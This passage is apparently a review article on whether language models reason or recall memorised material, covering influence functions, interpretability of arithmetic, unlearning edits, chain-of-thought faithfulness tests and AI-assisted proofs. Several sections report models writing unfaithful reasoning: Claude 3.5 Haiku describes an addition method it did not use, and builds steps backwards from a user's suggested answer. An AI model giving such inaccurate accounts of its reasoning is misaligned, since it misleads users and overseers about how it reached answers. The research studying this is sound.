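The influential documents for mathematical questions often contained a method instead. For example, the slope of a line through two points is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), so the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8) has a slope of 6/2 = 3. Documents that give this method as a formula or computer code were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions for the smaller model, and for all 20 for the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, whereas most factual questions had separate sets of influential documents. Questions that looked similar but needed no calculation mostly lacked this shared influence, so similar wording can't explain much of it.

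Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents rather than retrieving the answers. This is good evidence against item memorisation on these questions, but part of the contrast may come from what the sample contained. Far more web pages give the height of Everest than work out the slope between two particular points, and a document can't rank highly if it isn't in the sample. The researchers therefore searched a random part of the sample for the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found the answer to at least one step in documents outside the top 500, so the models had seen such answers without relying on them much. For slopes and equations, they found answers to only three steps.

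The sample of about 2.5 billion tokens was also only part of the pretraining data, so the models might depend on rare documents that it missed. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and they point out that the influential documents they did find were clearly relevant.

The results are weak evidence for or against pattern memorisation. A document containing the slope formula would influence both a model that understands when to use the formula and one that applies it to any two points. Asking for the slope of a line perpendicular to the one through (1, 2) and (3, 8) could distinguish them. The correct answer is −1/3, but a model that always applies the formula to the given points would probably answer 3.

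### Checking the estimates by retraining

Influence functions assume that training has reached a unique best set of weights, which is not true of large language models. Grosse and colleagues note that the estimates often match the results of actual retraining poorly. The estimates instead approximate a smaller change, in which the finished model adjusts to one document while otherwise staying close to its current behaviour.

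The direct way to check the influence of training documents is to remove them and retrain the model, which is practical only with small models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without the sentences that contain a particular fact or grammatical construction, so they knew which sentences had taught it. The training examples that influence functions ranked highly were relevant on average, but often did not contain the fact or construction.

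In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a related method that follows the effect of each piece of data through the steps of training. They compared its predictions with the results of retraining, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.17 to 0.22 over the full training run of a model with 86 million parameters, but 0.86 to 0.99 over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model. When they changed the random starting point or the training settings, the ranking of individual pieces of text changed almost completely, but the kinds of text that mattered stayed much the same.

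The method and models differ from those in the Command R study, so the numbers don't apply to it directly. But they do suggest that its finding about kinds of documents deserves more weight than the rank of any single document.

### Models trained on fully known data

Training a small model from scratch allows a cleaner test of reasoning, because the researchers choose its training data. Lee and colleagues trained models on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and problems that multiply and then add, but none that add and then multiply. All the test problems used this missing order, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3. A model with 152 million parameters solved all 200 test problems, while models trained without the arithmetic solved none.

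The model can't have memorised these problems or a routine for the whole sequence, so it must have learned the separate operations and combined them in a new order. But it stayed accurate only for numbers in the range it had trained on.

The researchers also repeated part of the training with some of the data removed. Without the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. This is stronger evidence than an influence estimate because it comes from retraining. However, the worked examples had the same layout as the test, so removing them may have kept the model from learning the answer format, not just the method.

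Other controlled experiments help explain why accuracy might follow frequency. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used synthetic problems in common and rare contexts. Models needed some exposure to a rare context in pretraining before they could carry their skills over to it, but a small amount was enough. A model that scores low on rare inputs may therefore have a general procedure but too little practice with such inputs to use it there.

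The form of the data matters as well as the amount. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), small models learned to handle new combinations of familiar steps when their training data included chains of thought, although earlier work had found such combinations difficult for similar models. The data also don't fully determine what a model learns. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) reports that small networks settled on either a reasoning or a memorising solution within a few thousand steps near the start of training, depending partly on when the researchers applied a penalty on large weights. The effect did not appear in two other standard tasks. Where it occurs, a person who knew every training document still could not tell from the documents alone which solution a model had learned.

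### Tracing exact wording in trillions of tokens

Exact text searches are practical even for large models, which are too expensive to retrain. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models with all of that model's training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model. The tool uses a sorted index to find the longest passages in the response that appear word for word in the data. It keeps the passages with the least common words and displays the documents that contain them. The process takes about 4.5 seconds.

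In one example, an OLMo model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME. One step of its solution calculated the number of ways to choose four things from ten:

10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210.

The tool found this line word for word in the data used for post-training. The model may have recalled the line, but it could have worked it out, since anyone who applies the standard formula to these numbers would write nearly the same line. The match also doesn't explain how the model selected this calculation for the problem. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as the cause of an output.

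A search that finds no matches is also inconclusive. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed variables. In longer passages, each new name interrupted the match, and the true source no longer ranked first. The tool could also miss a solution copied from the training data with new names and numbers, just as a search for leaked test questions misses reworded ones.

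Outsiders can't run even this search on most leading models, because the training data are secret. They have to estimate frequencies from public web text, which is a poor guide to the problems a company used in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The companies could do the tracing themselves. Several of the researchers behind the Command R study worked at Cohere, which gave them access to its private pretraining data, and Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider has the full training data.

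## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

Researchers need the training documents to trace an answer back to them, but they can study the model's computation if they have its weights. This helps because different methods can give identical answers. For example, a model that correctly adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99 may have stored all 10,000 sums, or it may add column by column.

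Wrong answers can be just as ambiguous. A model adding 36 and 59 will get 85 if it adds by columns and forgets the carry. It will also get 85 if it correctly works out that the last digit is 5, but wrongly estimates the total at 89 and picks the nearest number ending in 5.

To distinguish memorisation from calculation, researchers look for the components of a model that matter in a task, switch them off, and check which answers fail. If a model had stored each sum in a separate place, disabling one place would spoil only that sum, whereas disabling the carry in a model that adds column by column would spoil every sum that needs a carry.

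### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 when it answers immediately. A language model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) are hard to interpret directly, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the computation using millions of "features". Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "number ending in 6". The researchers then worked back from the answer to trace which features had contributed to it.

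Researchers found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to "the sum is near 92". Another works out the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to "the sum ends in 5". The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Haiku has evidently memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people have, but it uses the table as one part of a calculation.

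The team tested this account by suppressing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "ends in 6", the size estimate remained and the model answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the account is incomplete.

The feature for 6 plus 9 also works outside arithmetic problems, which a stored copy of "36 + 59 = 95" would not explain. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because each volume's year is 1959 plus its volume number. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

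When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed no such procedure. Haiku probably learned to explain addition from texts that teach it and learned to calculate separately, with nothing in training that forced the explanation to match the calculation.

The tracing method relies on a second network that reproduces Haiku's computation imperfectly, and each trace covers only one question. The method also does not explain how the model chooses which earlier tokens to use, although that choice can be the most important part of a task.

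### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already found something similar in four open models, including Llama 3 8B. They ran a model on a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced one component's activation with its value from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If this lowered the probability of 158 or raised that of 38, they counted the component as important.

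They then kept only the important components, known as a circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. The share of the model's performance that the circuit explains is

F = (s_circuit − s_none) / (s_full − s_none),

where s measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact, or with the full model. For Llama 3 8B, F was 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for each type of calculation, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in a layer.

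The researchers matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to simple rules. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more likely as the answer. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them together make 158 more likely.

Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%, and had less effect on other problems. The drop was partial because each problem relies on several rules. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the four models, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, brought accuracy close to zero. Disabling randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced accuracy much less.

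These results are evidence against the models storing a table of sums. About half a million pairs of non-negative whole numbers add up to 1,000 or less, far too many for 3,200 neurons to store one each. The neurons could store sums jointly, but then it would be surprising if so many responded to simple ranges and patterns. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use "neither robust algorithms nor memorization".

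Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. If reasoning means steps that depend on the question and still work when it changes, the heuristics qualify for the numbers they cover. Each applies only to inputs that fit its pattern, and together they can solve sums the model may never have seen. Human mental arithmetic also mixes memorised facts with estimates. But the heuristics would not qualify under Nwadike and colleagues' definition of reasoning as a search, because the model performs a fixed sequence of operations before it answers.

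The strongest reason to doubt that this is reasoning is that the rules cover only a limited range. Column addition uses one small table for numbers of any length, but a neuron tuned to results between 150 and 180 does not help with a result of 15,000. Even within their range, the heuristics fail on some problems. The problems Llama got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less support. It seems fair to call this limited reasoning, as long as nobody takes success with small numbers as evidence of a general procedure.

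The findings may not apply to every model. All four models can represent a number of several digits as one token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process digits one at a time may calculate differently. Writing out the steps could also let a model combine small sums into larger ones.

### Removing weights associated with memorised text

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried to remove memorised text from a model without damaging its other abilities. Like influence functions, their method relies on how sharply the model's prediction error curves as its weights change in different directions.

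A memorised passage has high curvature in weight directions specific to it, because a small change to the weights in those directions stops the model from reciting it. But the curvature in those directions is low when averaged over many texts. If one direction has a curvature of 10 for a single passage and zero for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000, their averages are 0.01 and 1. Removing the directions with the lowest average should therefore remove memorised passages and leave shared skills intact.

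The researchers estimated the curvature of each direction as a product λᵢμⱼ, where μⱼ describes the inputs to a layer and λᵢ describes how the error responds to its outputs. They kept the most curved directions until these accounted for 60% of the total:

Σ λᵢμⱼ (directions kept) ≥ 0.6 · Σ λᵢμⱼ (all directions).

They edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorised web passages word for word, and afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a set of historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Other abilities survived to different degrees:

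| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Memorised passages and quotations | 3–16% |

After the edit, the model made an arithmetic error on a GSM8K problem it had previously solved. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same steps and correctly calculated 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260, but the edited model got 220.

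Merullo and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the model had memorised its arithmetic and reasoned its way through the logic, because the removed directions could also contain precise calculation procedures that few texts use. A direction's average curvature depends on how widely the model uses it, so a rarely used procedure can look much like a stored passage.

After the edit, accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, changed little, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. Both kinds of question require memorised facts, so the edit seems to separate common knowledge from rare knowledge at least as much as it separates reasoning from memory.

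The tasks also differ in how easily they reveal damage, because a slightly wrong sum scores zero while a guess on a true-or-false logic problem is right half the time. The edit also did some general damage, raising the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

Comparing scores on GSM8K with scores on matched new problems such as GSM1k, before and after the edit, would be more informative. Damage to arithmetic should lower both scores by about the same amount, so a larger drop on GSM8K would suggest that the edit had also removed memorised solutions.

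Later work has found that the separation depends on where and how researchers look for it. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, trained an image classifier on photographs plus 500 images of random noise with arbitrary labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy was close to its maximum on photographs but only about 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose together as the researchers kept more directions.

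In another experiment, the researchers gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In one of the later layers, the method separated memorised labels from general skill well only when they measured curvature on correctly labelled images. This makes the method harder to apply to language models, because nobody can sort all the training text into memorised and general material beforehand.

The team also trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to infer a formula from examples. The models first learned to infer new formulas, then got worse at it as they memorised the formulas in their training data. Removing flat directions from one layer restored about half of the lost ability, which is good evidence that those directions held memorised material. The same edit to an attention layer only made the models worse.

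*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) estimated how much each weight in the open Pythia models had contributed to memorising particular passages, then set the most influential weights to zero. Zeroing a tiny share of the weights stopped the models from reciting the passages and had little effect on their prediction error for other text. In the smaller models, a single attention head was responsible for the recitation.

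Much of the weight change during memorisation was in the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input token. But zeroing embedding weights damaged general performance as quickly as it removed the memorised passages. The weights that change most during memorisation are therefore not necessarily the ones needed to reproduce the text.

### Validity and faithfulness of written steps

Outsiders can't run such experiments on most leading models, because the developers keep the weights private. Partly for this reason, Nwadike and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate the chain of thought. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, because it performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, while a search may need any number of steps.

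A chain of thought can be judged by its validity and its faithfulness. It is *valid* if each step is correct under the rules of the subject and consistent with the other steps and the conclusion. It is *faithful* if it reflects the intermediate information that the model actually used to reach its answer. A program can often check validity, for example by redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing a step that should matter and seeing whether the answer changes.

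Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 was valid but not faithful. The edited OLMo model reached a right answer through invalid steps. When asked to evaluate "False or not True and False", the original model wrongly answered True, while the edited one answered False, which Merullo and colleagues present as improved reasoning. But the edited model still wrongly evaluated "False or not True" as True. Its final answer was right only because it then joined that result to the last "False" with "and" instead of "or".

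Haiku explained the addition after answering, but steps written before an answer can also be unfaithful. In another of Anthropic's tests, Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer by dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the steps changed to fit.

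Nwadike and colleagues accept that chains of thought can be unfaithful, but see faithfulness as something to measure and improve. They cite training methods that make answers depend more on the written steps, and a critique of faithfulness tests that require a model to mention everything that influenced its answer.

### Planting a mistake in the chain of thought

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested faithfulness on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each problem. The researchers placed this argument at the start of a model's chain of thought, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They compared the result with the model's normal output, using only cases where the flawed argument contradicted the conclusion of the model's own reasoning.

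If o is the normal output and o′ the output after the insertion, the score for a problem is

RF = χ(o) · χ(o′) · κ(o, o′).

The consistency term χ is 1 if the reasoning and answer support the same conclusion, or if the model explicitly justifies a change of mind. The influence term κ is 1 if the insertion changes the conclusion of either the model's own reasoning or its answer. The output counts as faithful only if all three terms are 1.

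Across 12 open reasoning models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. On average, 70% of outputs were faithful in law, but only 28% in mathematics and 24% in code. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion. Some of these were "silent corrections", in which a model switched to another answer without pointing out the flaw.

Han and colleagues suggest that mathematics and code prompt such corrections because a model has to fix any local error to finish the problem, while a legal question may have several defensible answers. Memorisation could also explain them. The mathematics problems come from GSM8K and MMLU, which are public, so a model could remember the answer and ignore the planted argument. The researchers point out that the planted arguments are new, but a model could still recall the answer to an old question. Repeating the test on unpublished problems would help separate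 these explanations.

The formula also penalises some good reasoning. If a model identifies the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original conclusion, κ is zero and the output counts as unfaithful. A low score can therefore result from a model resisting a bad argument as well as from written reasoning that had no effect on its answer. Failures of influence were, however, less common than inconsistencies.

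Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the faithful share from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for format and correct answers don't encourage coherent steps. But a version of MiMo trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 58.7%, close to the base model's 59.3%. The versions contradicted the planted arguments on different sets of problems, so their scores don't cover exactly the same questions.

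After adjustment for differences between models and tasks, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness was 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero. A high benchmark score is therefore little reason to trust the steps a model writes.

Even valid and faithful steps can come from memory. Worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH are public, and a model that recites one will write correct steps. Because each word it writes depends on the words before it, inserting a mistake into the steps may change the answer. The recited solution would then pass the test of whether the steps influence the answer, and a memorised routine could pass for the same reason.

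Researchers have to change the question to detect a recalled derivation, then check whether the steps change in the right places, as Malek and colleagues did with the chameleon puzzle. Written steps that misdescribe how a model got its answer are not evidence that it memorised the answer. Haiku, for example, calculated 36 + 59 from the two numbers, but not in the way it described.

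## Problems with no known solution

A model can pass tests of its written steps by reciting a published solution, but not if nobody has solved the problem. Unsolved problems are the strongest form of novelty because no training data can contain their solutions. But they have no answer key, so people or programs have to check every proof.

### The First Proof tests

A slightly weaker test uses problems whose solutions exist but remain private. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most were small steps in larger works, and each had a proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared online or in a talk. The mathematicians posted the proofs in encrypted form and planned to release them about a week after the questions. Before publishing, they tried about 20 candidates on commercial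 models and kept a question only if the models did not turn up an existing answer.

The first round had no formal grading and no control over human help. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that companies' internal systems did far better than their public models. But Scientific American noted that several submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues checked by mathematicians, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

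In the second round, in June, the organisers ran the tests themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems with unpublished proofs of up to eight pages. The contributors had agreed not to discuss the problems with any AI service that retains data. Four systems had 24 hours and no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the others were harnesses, which are programs that call one or more models many times and check the output.

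Thirty specialists graded the 39 resulting proofs without knowing which system had written each one, and each proof had at least two referees. A proof passed if it was correct or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a specialist to fix it without further review.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing proof. The best system, ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six or seven, depending on borderline cases. It mainly uses ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but can consult other models. First Proof (2026) reports that both ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model did better in a third round in October:

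| System | June | Cost | October | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6–7 of 10 | $3,200 | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's model alone | 4–5 of 10 | $117 | 7 of 10 | $36 |

OpenAI's model was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June and GPT-6 Astra in October. These scores alone don't establish an improvement, because with ten problems per round the margin of error on the difference between seven and nine is roughly 34 percentage points, and the October problems may have been easier. The scores are still strong evidence against item memorisation, because no proofs of these problems had been published.

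### Adapting published proofs

An unpublished problem may still resemble a published one. One of the June problems came from Richard Schwartz, who had proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to form a Möbius band, a loop with a half twist. His published theorem doesn't cover the version he gave First Proof, which is about surfaces made of triangles that stretch in some directions and shrink in others. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve it fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years.

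Three systems solved the problem by adapting Schwartz's proof. Two of them kept his labels without citing the paper. Momus, a system from Princeton, applied his theorem directly to the new surfaces, which it does not cover, and the referees rejected its answer.

Momus used a known result without checking that it fitted the problem, which is the kind of mistake pattern memorisation predicts. The successful systems also relied heavily on published work, but they changed the argument where the new problem required it. Even if a journal would call this plagiarism, it counts as reasoning under the working definition used here.

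Other solutions relied less on a single paper. One system solved a problem about random equations with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. On a probability problem, ProofCouncil derived a criterion that is a form of a well-known conjecture, and used it to prove some apparently new cases. It probably worked the criterion out instead of looking it up, because it never mentioned the conjecture, and recognising it would have led to a published theorem that settles further cases.

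Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best on problems structurally similar to published results. On one geometry problem, no system made substantial progress.

### Open problems solved in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. By his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

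The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists four requirements that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed for such proofs. The code must compile, the theorem it states must mean the same as the original conjecture, the proof must establish exactly that theorem, and it must not exploit a flaw in Lean itself.

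Independent checks confirmed all four. The Lean community confirmed that the theorem matches its existing definition of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compile, that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted it. A later version of about 76,000 lines passed six checkers.

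Two other AI-assisted results, on whether solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, came out on the same day. Torres lists a readable proof for the Euler equations and a readable but incomplete one for the Navier–Stokes equations. A Lean check doesn't always settle whether a written proof is right. OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result came with both a written proof and a Lean proof, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed in October that the two do not correspond. The Riemann proof avoids this problem because Alpöge released only the Lean code.

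Recalling a stored answer can't explain the Riemann proof. A model could have learned from its training data that most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, but it could not have found a proof there. The Lean checks also rule out the possibility that the proof only looks convincing.

It is still unclear how much of the work consisted of recombining known techniques. A number theorist whom Torres cites says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Relying on published theorems doesn't make the proof any less an example of reasoning, since human mathematicians do the same, but it means the proof can't show how a model would do in a field with little literature.

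Human guidance also makes these results harder to interpret. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, so the proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. By contrast, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in October 2026, and it attributes almost all of them to a single AI agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, and a prompt can contain a useful hint.

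A Lean check also gives no information about how many attempts came before the successful one. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one valid proof in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 63% chance of finding a proof within 1,000 attempts if Lean discards the failures. Even that success rate takes considerable skill, because random text would practically never pass. But Lean, rather than the model, may be rejecting many of the steps that don't fit.

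*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a basic agent that alternates between a model's suggestions and Lean's checks. It reproduced a more elaborate agent's successes on one set of open problems, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. Some systems also use a great deal of ordinary computation. *Star Fleet Math* (Snyder) describes one whose agents can each use up to 2,000 virtual processors at a time to run search programs.

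### The Erdős problems and the need for a literature check

The argument from novelty fails if someone has already solved the problem. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, said that GPT-5 had found solutions to 10 unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others.

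Bloom objected that GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. He had listed the problems as open because he didn't know of those papers. Weil deleted the announcement. Finding the papers was useful because experts had overlooked them, but it was evidence of skill at searching, not of an ability to solve the problems.

The episode matters because so much of the evidence comes from Erdős's problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) called answers to them AI's greatest mathematical successes. Snyder warns that many problems listed as open already have informal or partial answers online.

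A literature search can't prove that a problem has no earlier solution, because a paper may state the same result in different terms. A failed search is stronger evidence when more experts follow the problem. It is hardly conceivable that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has gone unnoticed, but quite likely that a solution to a minor Erdős problem has.

Even after a thorough check, some solutions can't be classed simply as old or new. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that can amount to real research, and they say it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls.

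### Successes without a count of attempts

One proof shows that a system can solve an open problem, but estimating how often it can do so requires counting the failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that companies and researchers announce successes but not failures, and that they often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help.

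Some projects do report both numbers:

| Source | Problems | Attempted | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhuri | Open Erdős problems | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Chaudhuri | Conjectures about number sequences | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| Leech and colleagues, on OpenAI's release | Major open problems | about 4,000 | 372, some only in part | about 9% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom, for GPT-6 Astra | Selected open Erdős problems | 68 | 2 | 3% |

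Leech and colleagues estimate that 63% of OpenAI's 372 results fully solve their problem, which would be about 6% of the problems attempted. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. These figures can't be compared directly because the success rate depends on which problems are in the set.

How the problems were selected also affects the score. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. Mathematicians and AI systems had already solved many of Erdős's easier problems by then, so the 652 did not include them. GPT-6 Astra's score of 3% on the 68 therefore probably understates how well it would do on Erdős's problems as a whole. The other four models tested solved none. All five had a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance.

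### Chess puzzles chosen because a model failed them

Selecting problems that a model failed biases results in the other direction. In retrograde chess, the solver sees a position and works out which moves could or must have led to it. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) gave 12 such puzzles to GPT-6 Astra, which attempted each one twice without tools and twice with the ability to run code. It produced the required answer in two of 24 attempts without code and six of 24 with it.

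One puzzle asks for a legal game that reaches a given position in exactly 45 single moves. Astra found one of 47 moves and concluded that 45 was impossible, because a pawn on g6 would block a bishop's path from e8 to h5. In the published solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. In another puzzle, Astra ruled out a king's starting square because the enemy queen attacked it, although a king may begin its turn in check as long as its move gets it out.

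Pricope began with 58 puzzles and had Astra attempt each twice without code. Astra failed at least once on 47, and nearly all of the benchmark's 12 puzzles come from that group, so the success rate of two in 24 is not an estimate of Astra's ability at retrograde chess. On the original set, which is more informative, Astra solved 11 of the 58 puzzles (19%) both times.

The reported scores without code also include the attempts that Pricope used to select the puzzles. Suppose that a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 puzzles and attempts each one twice. It will fail about 25 of them both times. Its recorded score on those 25 is zero, but it would solve about half of them on a fresh attempt. Some of the apparent benefit of code could arise in the same way, because the attempts with code came later. Pricope acknowledges this and does not claim that code caused the difference.

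The individual errors are informative despite how Pricope selected the puzzles. The 45-move game disproves Astra's claim that no such game exists. Astra failed all four attempts at six of the puzzles. A model that has contributed to research mathematics can therefore still make elementary mistakes about fixed, familiar rules.

The cause of the mistakes is less clear. Pricope suggests that the training data contained few worked explanations of such puzzles, but did not measure this. The puzzles and their answers were public, but if they were in Astra's training data, it evidently failed to reproduce many of the answers. The puzzles may also be hard. The study has no human results for comparison. The required games are 35 to 60 single moves long, so one wrong move can spoil an answer, as in the long generated puzzles described earlier.

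### One system's proof and another model's score

How much of a model's benchmark score comes from memory depends on what that model saw in training, so a proof by one system does not validate another's score. For example, if Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, that would not show whether a different model that could write out 80% of GSM8K had solved those problems or remembered them.

Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ greatly on unpublished problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. But in First Proof's October round, every solution from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 contained major errors. The referees found the system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag of more than four months. The discrepancy could be due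 to memorised benchmark questions or to a real difference between writing research proofs and answering ordinary test questions.

Results also depend on the software around the model. ProofCouncil solved nine of the October problems using GPT-6 Astra as its base model, while Astra alone solved seven. A company's internal model may also be much stronger than the one it sells, so a proof by the internal model is weak evidence of what the commercial one can do.

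A proof doesn't show how a model answered the benchmark, even when the same model produced both the proof and the score. A model that can solve a competition problem may still recall the answer if it has seen it before. Its score may then be a fair estimate of what it can do on new questions, but showing that would still require a control set.
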